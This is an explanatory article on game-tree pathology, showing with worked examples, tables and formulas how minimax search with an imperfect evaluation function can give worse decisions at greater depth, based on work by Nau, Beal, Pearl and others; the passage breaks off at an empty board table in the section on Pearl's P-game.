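# Game-tree pathology: why searching deeper with an imperfect evaluation function can make decisions worse

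## What does a game program compute when it looks ahead?

Game-tree pathology occurs when a game-playing program chooses worse moves because it looks further ahead. It happens only in games with a certain structure, and only when the program has to stop looking before the end of the game. Dana Nau, in a doctoral thesis at Duke University, and Don Beal, a chess programmer at the University of London, discovered it independently around 1980 while studying how much a program gains by looking further ahead. Their results didn't fit what programmers observed, because chess programs of the time grew stronger with each extra move they looked ahead. The effect comes from the arithmetic used to combine many rough evaluations of future positions into one choice of move.

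### Game trees and forced wins

The theory concerns games such as chess, checkers and Othello, in which two players with opposed interests move in turn, with no dice and no hidden cards. A *game tree* is the diagram of all positions reachable from a starting position, with one branch for each legal move. The number of legal moves at a position is its *branching factor*, b, which is about 30 for most of a chess game.

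Every position in such a game has a fixed outcome under perfect play, even if nobody knows what it is. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, which laid out the basic design of chess programs, Shannon (1950) listed the possibilities: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Much of the work on pathology leaves out draws to simplify the mathematics. Every position is then a *forced win* for one player, who wins with perfect play whatever the opponent does.

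Working backwards from the end of the game shows which player can force a win. The results of the final positions are known. One move earlier, the player to move can force a win if at least one move leads to a position that this player wins. If every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, the opponent can force a win. Repeating this step labels every position in the tree with its winner, and a program with these labels would play perfectly.

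The game tree of chess is far too large to search completely. Shannon estimated that one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by about a thousand, so a game of forty moves a side has about 10^120 continuations.

### Estimating instead of solving

Programs therefore estimate how good a position is with an *evaluation function*, a rule that assigns the position a number without searching further. Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. Shannon acknowledged that such principles hold only statistically and that probably all of them fail in particular positions. Evaluation functions have improved enormously since. The announcement of version 19 of Stockfish, a leading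 chess engine, describes a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions (Stockfish, 2026). Like Shannon's sum, the network returns a number for a position.

A game program that looks ahead follows the possible moves and replies for some distance, scores the positions at the far end, and works backwards from those scores as though they were real results. This is called *minimaxing* because it takes the maximum of the scores where one player moves and the minimum where the other does. If the program only scored the position after each of its legal moves and picked the highest, it could be misled in the middle of an exchange. Shannon pointed out that halfway through an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead for just one move.

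In an example game, White collects points from Black. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The four resulting positions are the leaves of a tree two moves deep. The table gives each leaf's score in points for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Backed-up value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

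Black wants White's score to be low, so Black answers A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 2. These are the *backed-up values* of the two moves, which come from the positions searched below them rather than from evaluating them directly. White plays A because its backed-up value is higher. Black will not choose the reply worth 9, because a lower-scoring one is available.

Suppose the four scores in the table are correct, but the evaluation function scores the 2 as a 4. The smaller of 4 and 9 is 4, so B appears to be worth 4 points and A only 3. The program therefore plays B instead of A, and a competent opponent holds White to 2 points.

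Other errors on the same tree don't change the choice of move. If the function scores the 9 as 60, Black's best reply to B is still worth 2. If it scores the 3 as 20, the value of A rises only to 5, because Black switches to the other reply, and the program still chooses A. Minimaxing stops some errors and passes others up the tree. Nau and Beal eventually asked whether a deeper tree stops enough errors.

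In general, let e(s) be the evaluation of position s, and let the *search depth* d be the number of moves, counting both players, that the program looks ahead. Call the players Max and Min. The backed-up value of s is

$$V(s,d)=\begin{cases} e(s) & \text{if } d=0,\\[2pt] \max_{s'} V(s',d-1) & \text{if Max is to move at } s,\\[2pt] \min_{s'} V(s',d-1) & \text{if Min is to move at } s,\end{cases}$$

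where s′ ranges over the positions one move away from s. If the game is already over at s, the actual result takes the place of the estimate. To choose a move, Max compares the values V(s′, d − 1) of the available moves and takes the highest, breaking ties at random. The example above has d = 2.

Many papers use an equivalent "negamax" form, which scores every position for the side to move. What is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so a position's value is then the largest of its successors' values with their signs reversed, and one rule does the work of two. The moves chosen are the same. (A variant scores each position for the player who has just moved, which flips all the signs and changes nothing else.)

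### Why more depth ought to help

A tree with branching factor b has b^d positions at depth d, so for b = 30 there are 810,000 positions four moves ahead and 729 million at six. Pruning methods such as alpha-beta reduce the number a program must examine by skipping branches that cannot affect the backed-up value. Even with pruning, searching deeper takes more computation, so programmers needed a reason to think it was worthwhile.

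Kaindl (1988), in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, attributed the benefit of deeper search in chess to threats that the evaluation function misses. A function that counts pieces takes no account of a pawn move that attacks two rooks at once, but a search plays the threat out until a rook has left the board, and then the count is right. Kaindl preferred this explanation to the common argument that positions nearer the end of a game are easier to judge, so a deeper search starts from better estimates. That argument is plausible but shaky for chess. Kaindl found no such improvement in the evaluation functions that chess programs actually used, and Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, called them notoriously inaccurate in the endgame.

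Match results were more persuasive than either argument. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) traces the first attempts to relate search effort to playing strength to 1978, when James Gillogly and Monroe Newborn worked on the question separately. Newborn compared the number of positions that various programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results. Ken Thompson used a cleaner method in an experiment published in 1982. He played twenty-game matches between copies of Belle, the reigning computer chess champion, that differed only in search depth, from three moves to eight. The copy that searched one move deeper won all five matches. Depth 4 beat depth 3 by 16 to 4, and depth 8 beat depth 7 by 16½ to 3½. Each extra move added about 250 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, enough for the stronger side to expect roughly four of every five points.

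Heinz objected that twenty games are far too few to determine the size of the gain. Its direction is harder to dispute, because all five lopsided matches went the same way. Heinz's own experiment, which used 17,150 games by the commercial program Fritz 6, found diminishing returns rather than harm from deeper search at depths from 5 to 12. As the depths increased, the deeper copy won less often and drew more, while its share of losses stayed steady. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) names the hardware that made deeper trees possible as a key reason for the success of *Deep Blue*, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

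### What counts as getting worse

*Pathology* occurs when a deeper search that stops before the end of the game gives less reliable values or worse moves than a shallower one. The word reflects surprise at this result because, as *Pathology in Single Agent Search* explains, more effort should have the opposite effect.

A search that follows every line to the end of the game uses no estimates. It works backwards from real results, as in the labelling of forced wins, so it is right however poor the evaluation function is. Enough depth therefore brings perfect play on any finite tree. Pathology concerns shallower searches, which are the only ones a program can complete for most of a game like chess.

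The definition speaks of values and of moves, and they need separate yardsticks. *Evaluation error* is how far, or how often, a position's estimated value departs from its true value. *Decision accuracy* is the probability that the move chosen is a correct one, measured where the choice matters. It often does not matter: in a position where every move wins, or every move loses, even a random choice costs nothing against perfect play. Nau therefore looked only at what he called critical positions, where some moves keep a forced win and others throw it away. When the program compares one winning move with one losing move, the arithmetic is

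$$\text{decision accuracy}=P(\text{winning move scores higher})+\tfrac12\,P(\text{tie}),$$

since a tie leaves the program to guess. A program that always guesses gets 0.5.

A smaller evaluation error does not always lead to better decisions, because a program's choice depends only on which move has the highest estimate. Suppose three moves have true values 4, 1 and −2. If the program overestimates each by 3 points, its estimates are 7, 4 and 1, and it still picks the best move because an error common to all the moves does not change their order. If it instead underestimates the first move by 2 points, overestimates the second by 2 and gets the third right, its estimates are 2, 3 and −2. The average error has fallen from 3 points to 1⅓, but the program now picks the wrong move.

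*Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, studied the chess endgame of king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate. The researchers added random noise to those numbers and had a program search using the noisy values. With light or moderate noise, searching deeper reduced the evaluation error slightly at best and sometimes increased it. Yet the program played better as it searched deeper, until the improvement levelled off. This happened because the search shifted the backed-up values together. When a program takes the smallest of several noisy numbers, it tends to take one that the noise has lowered, and the steps higher in the tree do not undo this. The researchers compared the shift to adding a constant to every evaluation. Once they allowed for it, the remaining error fell with depth.

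### Two discoveries

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980), a summary of Nau's 1979 thesis, reports almost universal agreement that deeper search improves decisions, but notes that the evidence was purely empirical. Nau built a mathematical model and proved that on infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. Chess and checkers did not appear to behave this way, but Nau suspected that most games have this tendency and that other factors usually override it.

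Beal wanted to improve a chess program by methods that would work for any game, and set out to calculate how much more reliable a backed-up value is than a direct evaluation. The calculation used a simple model in which every position is won or lost and the evaluation function makes rare, independent mistakes. In this model, backed-up values were slightly less reliable than direct evaluations. Beal called the result "disappointing" in the 1980 paper and concluded that the model must lack some essential property of real games.

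An edited version of that paper is a chapter of Beal's thesis, *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999), which collects two decades of work on the problem. The chapter lists six possible explanations. One is that a real evaluation function's errors are related to the true values. Another is that the true values in real game trees follow a different pattern from the one in the model. A third is that Beal measured the wrong thing, because the model measured only the error in values, whereas a game program has to choose a move. This third explanation cannot be the whole answer, because Nau had measured the choice of move directly and found that it could also get worse with depth.

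## How can backing up values make errors grow?

Beal's 1980 model is simple enough to count the errors that minimaxing stops and those that it passes up the tree. Luštrek (2007), in *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, a doctoral thesis in Slovene on searches that get worse with depth, reduces the model to five assumptions:

- Every position has the same number of legal moves, b.
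- Every position is either won or lost, and the evaluation function returns only "won" or "lost".
- The share of lost positions is the same at every level of the tree.
- The values of positions on the same level are independent of one another.
- The evaluation function misreads a leaf with a fixed probability, whatever the search depth and whatever the leaf's true value.

"Won" and "lost" describe a position from the viewpoint of the player about to move. A winning move leads to a lost position because the opponent moves next.

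### The balance point

A position is lost if all b moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Suppose a share k of the positions on one level is lost, so that 1 − k is won. Because the values are independent, all b moves from a position on the level above lead to won positions with probability (1 − k)^b. The share of lost positions on that higher level is therefore

$$k'=(1-k)^b .$$

The third assumption requires k′ to equal k. The value that satisfies this is the *balance point*, written w_b. For b = 2 the equation becomes k² − 3k + 1 = 0, whose relevant solution is

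$$w_2=\frac{3-\sqrt5}{2}\approx 0.382 .$$

About 38% of positions are then lost and 62% won. Having the move is an advantage in this model because a single good move is enough to win. The advantage grows with the number of moves available, so the balance point falls to about 0.245 for b = 5 and 0.066 for b = 40.

If the share of lost positions at the leaves is off the balance point, it moves further away as values are backed up. Slightly too many lost positions at the leaves produce too few on the level above, then too many on the next, and each swing is larger than the last. With b = 2 and 39% of the leaves lost, the share of lost positions is 45% ten levels up and 87% twenty levels up. If half the leaves are lost, it reaches 98% after only ten levels. Almost every position on a level is then a win for the same player. Beal and several later researchers kept their trees at the balance point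 so that the outcome at the top would stay in doubt.

### Two ways to misread a position

Let p be the probability that the program judges a lost position to be won, and q the probability that it judges a won position to be lost. Beal's first paper averaged the two, but later work separated them, which makes it easier to see how errors grow. The derivation below follows Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*.

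In a lost position, every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program reads the position correctly only if it reads all b of these correctly. One mistake is enough to create a winning move that doesn't exist, so one level up the error becomes

$$p'=1-(1-q)^b .$$

A won position has at least one winning move, and it may have several. The program reads the position as lost only if every move appears to lose. It must therefore misread every winning move and read every losing move correctly. If j of the b moves win, this happens with probability p^j(1 − q)^(b−j). Averaging over the possible values of j gives

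$$q'=\frac{1}{1-k'}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\binom{b}{j}k^{j}(1-k)^{b-j}\,p^{j}(1-q)^{b-j}.$$

The sum is the probability that a position is won but the program evaluates it as lost. Dividing it by 1 − k′, the share of won positions, gives the error rate among won positions. Luštrek credits the exact formula to a 1982 analysis by Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams. Beal had used a simpler approximation that works when errors are rare.

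Suppose a tree with b = 2 is at the balance point, and the evaluation function misjudges 10% of won leaves and 10% of lost leaves. To recognize a lost position one level above the leaves, the program must judge both moves correctly. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the error rate for lost positions rises from 10% to 19%.

Among won positions, about 76% have one winning move and 24% have two. The program misjudges a position with one winning move if it misreads that move and reads the other correctly, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It misjudges a position with two only if it misreads both, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average error over won positions is 7.1%, so here the search has reduced the error from 10%.

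Lost positions make up 38.2% of the total and won positions 61.8%, so the overall error is 0.382 × 19% + 0.618 × 7.1%, or about 11.7%. The values from a one-level search are therefore less reliable than those from evaluating the positions directly.

At the next level, the error rate for lost positions falls to 13.7%, because the won positions below them have a low error rate. The rate for won positions rises to 14.3%, because the lost positions below them have a high one. Both rates are now above the original 10%, and the overall error is 14.1%. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

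| Levels searched below the position | Lost positions read as won | Won positions read as lost | Overall error | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 48.0% | 39.3% | 63.4% |

The last column concerns a program choosing between one winning and one losing move, after searching the given number of levels below each. If it misreads neither, it chooses correctly. If it misreads exactly one, the moves look alike and it guesses. If it misreads both, it chooses wrongly. The probability of a wrong choice is

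$$pq+\tfrac12\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

so decision accuracy is 1 − (p + q)/2. It falls from 90% to about 63% over ten levels. Measuring choices instead of values therefore does not rescue Beal's model. Bratko and Gams also calculated the error in the choice of move and, as Luštrek reports, found pathology for every combination of settings they tried.

### Why the errors do not level off at a harmless rate

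The program backs up its evaluations by the same rule that determines the true values, so the share of positions it labels as lost also follows k′ = (1 − k)^b and is just as unstable.

In the example, 38.2% of the leaves are lost. The program correctly labels 90% of them but mislabels 10% of the won leaves as lost, so it labels 40.6% of all leaves as lost. This is slightly above the balance point, and each level of backing up moves the share further from that point, alternately below and above it. The share labelled lost is 35% after one level, 42% after two, 58% after ten and 93% after sixteen, while the true share stays at 38%. After enough levels, the program labels nearly every position as lost if the number of levels is even, which is wrong for 62% of positions, and as won if it is odd, which is wrong for 38%. All moves then look alike, so the program can only guess between them.

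Bratko and Gams identified this outcome. The swings are absent only when the share of leaves read as lost exactly equals the balance point. Even then, the errors grow, because mistakes about lost and won positions both become more common, although they cancel in the total.

The assumption that positions are only won or lost matters here. In *Why Minimax Works*, Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) found no such growth in error in a model with real-number position values, even though those values were still independent.

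### How fast small errors grow

If mistakes are rare, the chance of two at once is negligible, and both formulas become much simpler. A lost position has b moves that the program might misread, so p′ ≈ bq. A won position is at risk only if it has exactly one winning move. At the balance point, the share of won positions with exactly one winning move is b·w_b²/(1 − w_b)², so

$$q'\approx \frac{b\,w_b^2}{(1-w_b)^2}\,p .$$

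For b = 2 this share is the 76% from the example. One level therefore multiplies the error by 2 in lost positions and by 0.764 in won positions. Since the two error rates feed into each other, two levels multiply both of them by

$$\left(\frac{b\,w_b}{1-w_b}\right)^2 = 2\times0.764\approx1.528\quad\text{for } b=2 .$$

An error rate of 1% grows to about 1.5% after the first two levels. An error rate of 10% grows by a smaller factor over those levels, 1.41, because two mistakes in the same family of positions are less rare.

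Beal calculated the square root of this factor, the average growth per level, for several branching factors. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| b | Growth per level | Growth per two levels | Cut in leaf error needed to cancel two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.62 | 2.6 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.97 | 3.9 | 74% |
| 20 | 2.37 | 5.6 | 82% |
| 40 | 2.82 | 8.0 | 87% |

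Errors grow for every branching factor b of two or more, because the balance point is always higher than 1/(b + 1), the only value at which errors would hold steady. For large b, the growth per level rises roughly with the logarithm of b. Beal warned against approximating the balance point as 1/(b + 1), because this makes the effect disappear.

A single error is still unlikely to reach the top. In *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, Lim and Lee (2006) proved that changing the value of one randomly chosen position alters the value two levels above it with probability at most 1/b. But b² positions feed into that higher value, and any of them may be wrong, so the number of possible errors grows faster than minimaxing can filter them out.

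### How much better the deeper leaves would have to be

The fifth assumption rules out an evaluation function that becomes more accurate towards the end of the game. The computer scientist Judea Pearl asked in the early 1980s how large such an improvement would have to be.

When each position has two moves (b = 2), searching two moves deeper multiplies a small leaf error rate by another 1.528. For the deeper search to be at least as accurate, the evaluation function's error rate must fall by at least the same factor on the deeper leaves. An error rate of 1% would have to fall to about 0.65% two moves deeper, 0.43% four moves deeper and 0.12% ten moves deeper. If it falls more slowly, the deeper search is still less accurate than the shallower one, though by less than if the rate had stayed at 1%.

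Luštrek reports that Pearl considered the necessary improvement unrealistic, and Luštrek puts it at just over 50% for every two levels when b = 2. That figure matches the 53% growth in the error, though a 35% cut is enough to cancel it. Larger branching factors require much more improvement. At b = 40, two extra moves of search would have to eliminate seven out of eight mistakes. According to Luštrek, specialists in game-playing programs doubted that evaluation functions become sufficiently more accurate deeper in the tree.

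Lim and Lee found a similar requirement for a different source of error. Many programs save time by discarding moves that look bad without searching them, and occasionally discard one that matters. Lim and Lee added these mistakes to Pearl's version of the recurrences and found that a constant rate of them also overwhelms the filtering. For b = 2 at the balance point, the growth over two levels peaks at about 1.537, when the program misjudges about 10% of won positions and no lost ones.

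They also simulated trees with five moves per position, in which neighbouring positions had related values. At the root, the program discarded each move with a probability of 10%. Lowering that probability by a fixed amount at each level did not stop errors from building up, even when it reached zero by the sixth level. The errors stopped building up when the probability was instead multiplied by a sufficiently small constant every two levels. Pearl likewise requires errors to shrink by a constant factor, because they multiply with depth.

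### When the average hides the errors

A real game need not be exactly at the balance point, so the argument may seem to rely on it too heavily. Away from that point, the overall error can fall with depth. If half the leaves are lost, with b = 2 and a 10% leaf error as before, the overall error is only 3.3% after ten levels.

The improvement is misleading because by then 98% of positions are lost, and the program evaluates almost all of those correctly. It misjudges 84% of the few that are won. When it has to choose between a winning and a losing move, one of the two resulting positions is of the rare kind, so its decision accuracy is about 57%, worse than the 63% in the balanced tree.

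Lim and Lee describe the general pattern when nearly all positions have the same value. Moderate errors on those positions die out as values are backed up, but small errors on the rare positions with a different value grow by a factor approaching b for every two levels. To avoid being misled by the average, Pearl counted only the positions in which the available moves have different values.

This weakens the objection that the model is artificially balanced, but the model still assumes that neighbouring positions are independent. Rare won positions can appear scattered among lost ones only because of that assumption.

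### Where in the tree the error enters

The same arithmetic shows which positions make errors grow. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, considered a position with two moves and an evaluation function that gives the wrong value for each resulting position independently with probability e. Each move either wins or loses, so the original position is one of four types.

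| Type | First move | Second move | Error after searching one level | Value at e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wins | wins | e² | 1% |
| B | wins | loses | e(1 − e) | 9% |
| C | loses | wins | e(1 − e) | 9% |
| D | loses | loses | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% |

Evaluating the position directly would give an error of e, or 10%. Searching one level reduces the error in types A, B and C and increases it only in type D, where every move loses. In Beal's balanced tree, type D accounts for 38% of positions, types B and C together for 47%, and type A for 15%. Weighting the errors by these shares again gives an average error of 11.7%.

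Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that every interesting game has regions of *local pathology*, where a shallower search gives more reliable values. They argued that a game is not interesting if the same player always wins, and that the other player could never win without positions of type D. Wilson, Parker and Nau had earlier made the weaker claim, in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, that such regions are likely even in games that are not pathological overall. Zuckerman and colleagues also used the four formulas to design a search that discards a backed-up value when evaluating the position directly would be more reliable.

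The first part of the argument is sound. If a position is lost and the game is not yet over, every move loses by definition, so nearly any real contest contains positions of type D. Whether a deeper search does harm there depends on what lies below them, as Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge. Each losing move gives the opponent a won position, and the opponent may have one winning reply or two. With a 10% leaf error, a search two levels deep misreads the original position with the following probabilities:

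- 2.0% if the opponent has two winning replies to both moves;
- 9.9% if the opponent has two winning replies to one move and one to the other;
- 17.2% if the opponent has only one winning reply to each move.

Only the last figure is worse than the 10% error of a direct evaluation. In Beal's balanced tree, 58% of type D positions fall into that last group, so a two-level search still helps with the other 42%.

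When e is small, a level of search roughly doubles the error in type D positions (where every move loses), leaves it unchanged in types B and C, and removes it in type A (where every move wins). The average error therefore rises only if type D is more common than type A. In the balanced tree, type D makes up 38.2% of positions and type A 14.6%, and the difference of 23.6% gives exactly Beal's growth factor of 1.236 per level. A level of search could still reduce the average error in a game with many type D positions, provided that type A positions were more common.

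The claim depends most on the assumption that errors are independent, which Zuckerman and colleagues state in a footnote. They accept that this is not true of real evaluation functions, since a function that misjudges a position will probably also misjudge the positions one move later. In the extreme case, the function misjudges either both resulting positions or neither, still with probability 10%. The error in type D is then 10%, the same as for a direct evaluation. In types B and C it is zero, because misjudging both positions only swaps which move appears to win, so the original position still looks won. In type A it rises to 10%. Across Beal's balanced tree, the overall error after one level is 5.3%, about half the error without searching.

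Real evaluation functions lie between these cases. As long as the function misjudges each resulting position as often as the original, one level of search can never reduce the error in type D, but shared errors can make the increase very small. In the rook endgame studied by Sadikov and colleagues, much of the error was shared, and play improved with depth even where the values became no more accurate. Worse values therefore don't necessarily lead the program to choose worse moves. A position of type D has no correct move to miss, so its increased error does damage only higher in the tree, when it hides a winning move from the opponent or makes the program prefer a worse line of play.

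## Why do choices become random on some trees?

In Beal's model, the evaluation function returns only "won" or "lost", and positions are won or lost at random. Nau's theorems don't depend on either assumption. They cover functions with many possible scores, and the earliest one concerns trees in which won and lost positions follow a fixed pattern. On almost all of these trees, a program that searches deep enough does no better than picking moves at random.

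### The trees G(m, n)

Nau defined a family of trees G(m, n), where m and n are whole numbers. In every won position, the player to move has m winning moves and n losing moves. In every lost position, all m + n moves lose. The trees are infinite, but cutting one off anywhere produces a finite game, and the results hold for that game as long as the search stops before the cut.

Every won position in such a tree is therefore critical, and a player who moves at random there has probability m/(m + n) of choosing a winning move.

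The simplest tree is G(1, 1), where a won position always has one winning and one losing move. In Beal's balanced tree, 15% of positions had two winning moves, and one level of search removed nearly all small errors in those positions. G(1, 1) has no such positions, so small errors in a function that returns only "won" or "lost" double every two levels, instead of growing by 53% as in Beal's tree.

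Nau's evaluation function returns a whole number from 0 to r, and a high number means that Max should win. The probability of each score depends only on which player can win the position, and the distributions for the two players are mirror images. Kaindl lists the key assumptions: every position has the same number of moves, every critical position has the same mix of winning and losing moves, and the errors are independent and identically distributed.

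Let D(d) be the decision accuracy in a won position when the program searches to depth d. Nau proved that, for almost every choice of the score probabilities and for all but finitely many pairs of m and n,

$$\lim_{d\to\infty} D(d)=\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

This limit is the accuracy of a random choice. Here, "almost every" means that if someone drew the score probabilities at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. One exception is a perfect evaluation function, which always scores Max's wins above Min's.

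### How the moves come to look alike

In the doctoral thesis behind the theorem, *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees*, Nau (1979) calculated the decline for several evaluation functions on G(1, 1). One returns scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in positions that Max can win, and with those probabilities in reverse order in positions that Min can win.

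Suppose Max has to choose between a winning and a losing move. If the program evaluates the two resulting positions directly, the winning move scores higher 65% of the time and the two tie 20% of the time. The program picks at random when they tie, so its decision accuracy is 65% plus half of 20%, or 75%.

If the program searches one move deeper, it considers Min's two replies to each of Max's moves and gives the move the lower of the two resulting scores. Both replies to the winning move lead to positions that Max can win. The move gets the top score of 3 only if both of these positions score 3, so the probability of a 3 falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The losing move's score drops less because it was already low, and its probability of a 0 rises only from 40% to 46%. The two moves' scores are now more alike, and accuracy drops to 68.9%.

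The table shows what happens at greater depths. The tie column follows from the thesis's score probabilities.

| Search depth | Winning move scores 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | Losing move scores 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | Tie | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40% | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10% | 20% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 19 / 32 / 33 / 16% | 46 / 33 / 17 / 4% | 26% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 3 / 37 / 52 / 8% | 5 / 45 / 45 / 5% | 41% | 56.0% |
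| 9 | 0 / 27 / 73 / 0% | 0 / 28 / 72 / 0% | 60% | 50.7% |
| 13 | 0 / 4 / 96 / 0% | 0 / 4 / 96 / 0% | 92% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Nau's 1980 summary attributes the random choices to ties, because all the moves increasingly receive the same backed-up value and the program has to guess. This eventually happens, but in this example most of the decline in decision quality comes earlier. At depth 9, the moves still have different values 40% of the time, but the difference is almost useless because the losing move is nearly as likely as the winning one to have the higher value.

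The value that the moves converge on depends on whether the search depth is odd or even. In this example it is 2 at odd depths, where all moves look fairly good, and 1 at even depths, where they all look fairly bad. Nau called this behaviour "manic-depressive", a term suggested by Thomas Truscott, a co-author of the chess program Duchess. Writers of chess and checkers programs had noticed the same swings. The swings occur because whichever player makes the last move in the search can pick the most favourable of the final scores, including those that are favourable only by mistake.

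A better evaluation function delays the decline. The best one in the thesis's examples chooses correctly 99.6% of the time at depth 1, 97.2% at depth 5, 83.9% at depth 9 and 51.5% at depth 15. If the function is worse than guessing, deeper search improves the choices. With the probabilities in the first example reversed, accuracy rises from 25% towards 50%. In both cases, backing up the scores gradually erases the information in them.

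### The exceptions

The theorem allows a finite number of exceptions for each evaluation function. Nau searched for these exceptions by computer for m up to 22 and n up to 20. For a function with twelve possible scores, accuracy tends to 100% on G(3, 1), where a won position has three winning moves and one losing move. On G(1, 1) and G(2, 1), accuracy tends to that of a random choice.

Pathology generally appeared when the total number of moves was large or when winning moves were scarce compared with losing ones. Nau related this scarcity to what evaluation functions measure. A good chess position usually offers a variety of good moves, but when winning moves are much scarcer than losing ones, most moves lose even from a won position.

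The proof also gives a branching factor beyond which no exceptions remain. For the twelve-score function, this is 338, about ten times the branching factor of chess. The computer search found pathology at far smaller branching factors, so the bound is very conservative.

The result requires independent errors. Bachet's game, a relative of Nim in which players take turns removing objects from a pile, has the same pattern of winning and losing moves as G(m, n). But in Bachet's game, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the evaluation function gives that position the same score each time, so the errors are not independent. Nau reported that decision accuracy in this game does not depend on search depth.

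### The 1983 theorem

In 1983 Nau published a more general theorem that applies to any tree with a constant branching factor b, whatever the pattern of won and lost positions. The proof depends only on how often the evaluation function returns its highest possible score, not on the positions' true values.

Let h be that highest score, and let c be the lowest probability with which any position in the tree receives it. The scores of different positions may depend on one another, but only to a limited extent. A number ρ ≥ 1 is a *dependence bound* if, for every position g,

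$$\Pr[e(g)=h\mid C]\ \ge\ \frac{\Pr[e(g)=h]}{\rho},$$

where C is any information about the scores of other positions at the same depth. If the scores are independent, ρ is 1. If ρ is 2, knowing the other scores can at most halve a position's chance of the top score. In every case, a leaf receives the top score with probability at least c/ρ, whatever the scores of the other leaves.

Let x = c/ρ, and suppose the evaluation function scores each leaf for the player who has just moved there. One level up, that player chooses among b leaves and needs only one with the top score, so the position has the best possible value for that player with probability at least 1 − (1 − x)^b. Two levels up, the opponent chooses and will avoid that value unless all b moves lead to it, which happens with probability at least [1 − (1 − x)^b]^b.

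Repeating these two steps gives the recursion

$$s_i(b,x)=\begin{cases} x & \text{if } i=0,\\[2pt] 1-\big(1-s_{i-1}(b,x)\big)^b & \text{if } i \text{ is odd},\\[2pt] \big(s_{i-1}(b,x)\big)^b & \text{if } i>0 \text{ is even}.\end{cases}$$

In a search of depth d, the value of each available move comes from d − 1 levels of backing up. The probability that all b moves receive the same extreme value, and therefore tie, is at least

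$$\big(s_{d-1}(b,\,c/\rho)\big)^b .$$

The following table starts the recursion at x = 0.5 with two moves per position.

| Levels backed up, i | s_i(2, 0.5) | Minimum probability of a tie at search depth i + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.750 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.563 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.809 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.654 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.880 | 77% |
| 6 | 0.775 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.901 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.981 | 96% |
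| 12 | 0.999 | 99.8% |

The number rises at odd levels and falls at even ones, but each rise is larger than the fall that follows. If x is 0.3 instead, the falls are larger, and the values at levels 2, 4 and 6 are 0.26, 0.20 and 0.14, continuing towards zero. The balance point w_b from Beal's model, which is about 0.382 for b = 2, separates these two outcomes.

A large branching factor causes pathology because the balance point falls towards zero as b grows. Suppose every position has a 20% chance of the top score and ρ is 2, so that x is 0.1. The balance point is 0.103 for b = 21 and just under 0.1 for b = 22, so with 22 or more moves per position, the probability of a tie approaches 1 as depth increases.

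When x starts far above the balance point, it gets close to 1 within a few levels. With b = 10 and x = 0.2, the recursion gives 0.89, 0.32, 0.98 and 0.81 at the first four levels, and is within a millionth of 1 after six.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires every position, even a hopeless one, to have at least some minimum chance c, greater than zero, of receiving the top score. Many sensible evaluation functions do not meet this condition. For example, a function that counts chess pieces never gives its highest score to a player who has lost a queen, so c is zero and the theorem does not apply.

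If the function has many possible scores, c may be above zero but tiny. The twelve-score function from the thesis gives its top score to lost positions with probability 1/78. With independent errors, that again requires a branching factor of 338.

The dependence bound rules out another common situation. If positions reached from the same parent tend to be similarly strong, low scores for some can make a top score for another very unlikely, and the theorem allows only a limited effect of this kind.

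These conditions are sufficient for pathology but not necessary. Nau therefore tested games that do not meet all of them.

### A board-splitting game

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) used a game that Judea Pearl had invented to analyse the efficiency of search procedures, later known as the *P-game*. In the version with two moves per position, each square of the board starts with a 1 or a 0, chosen at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts the remainder in half horizontally and discards one half. They continue in turn until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who made the last move wins, and if it contains a 0, the other player wins. For a larger branching factor b, each move cuts the board into b equal parts and keeps one.

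A game on the following 4 by 4 board takes four moves. The second player moves last and therefore wins on the 1s.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
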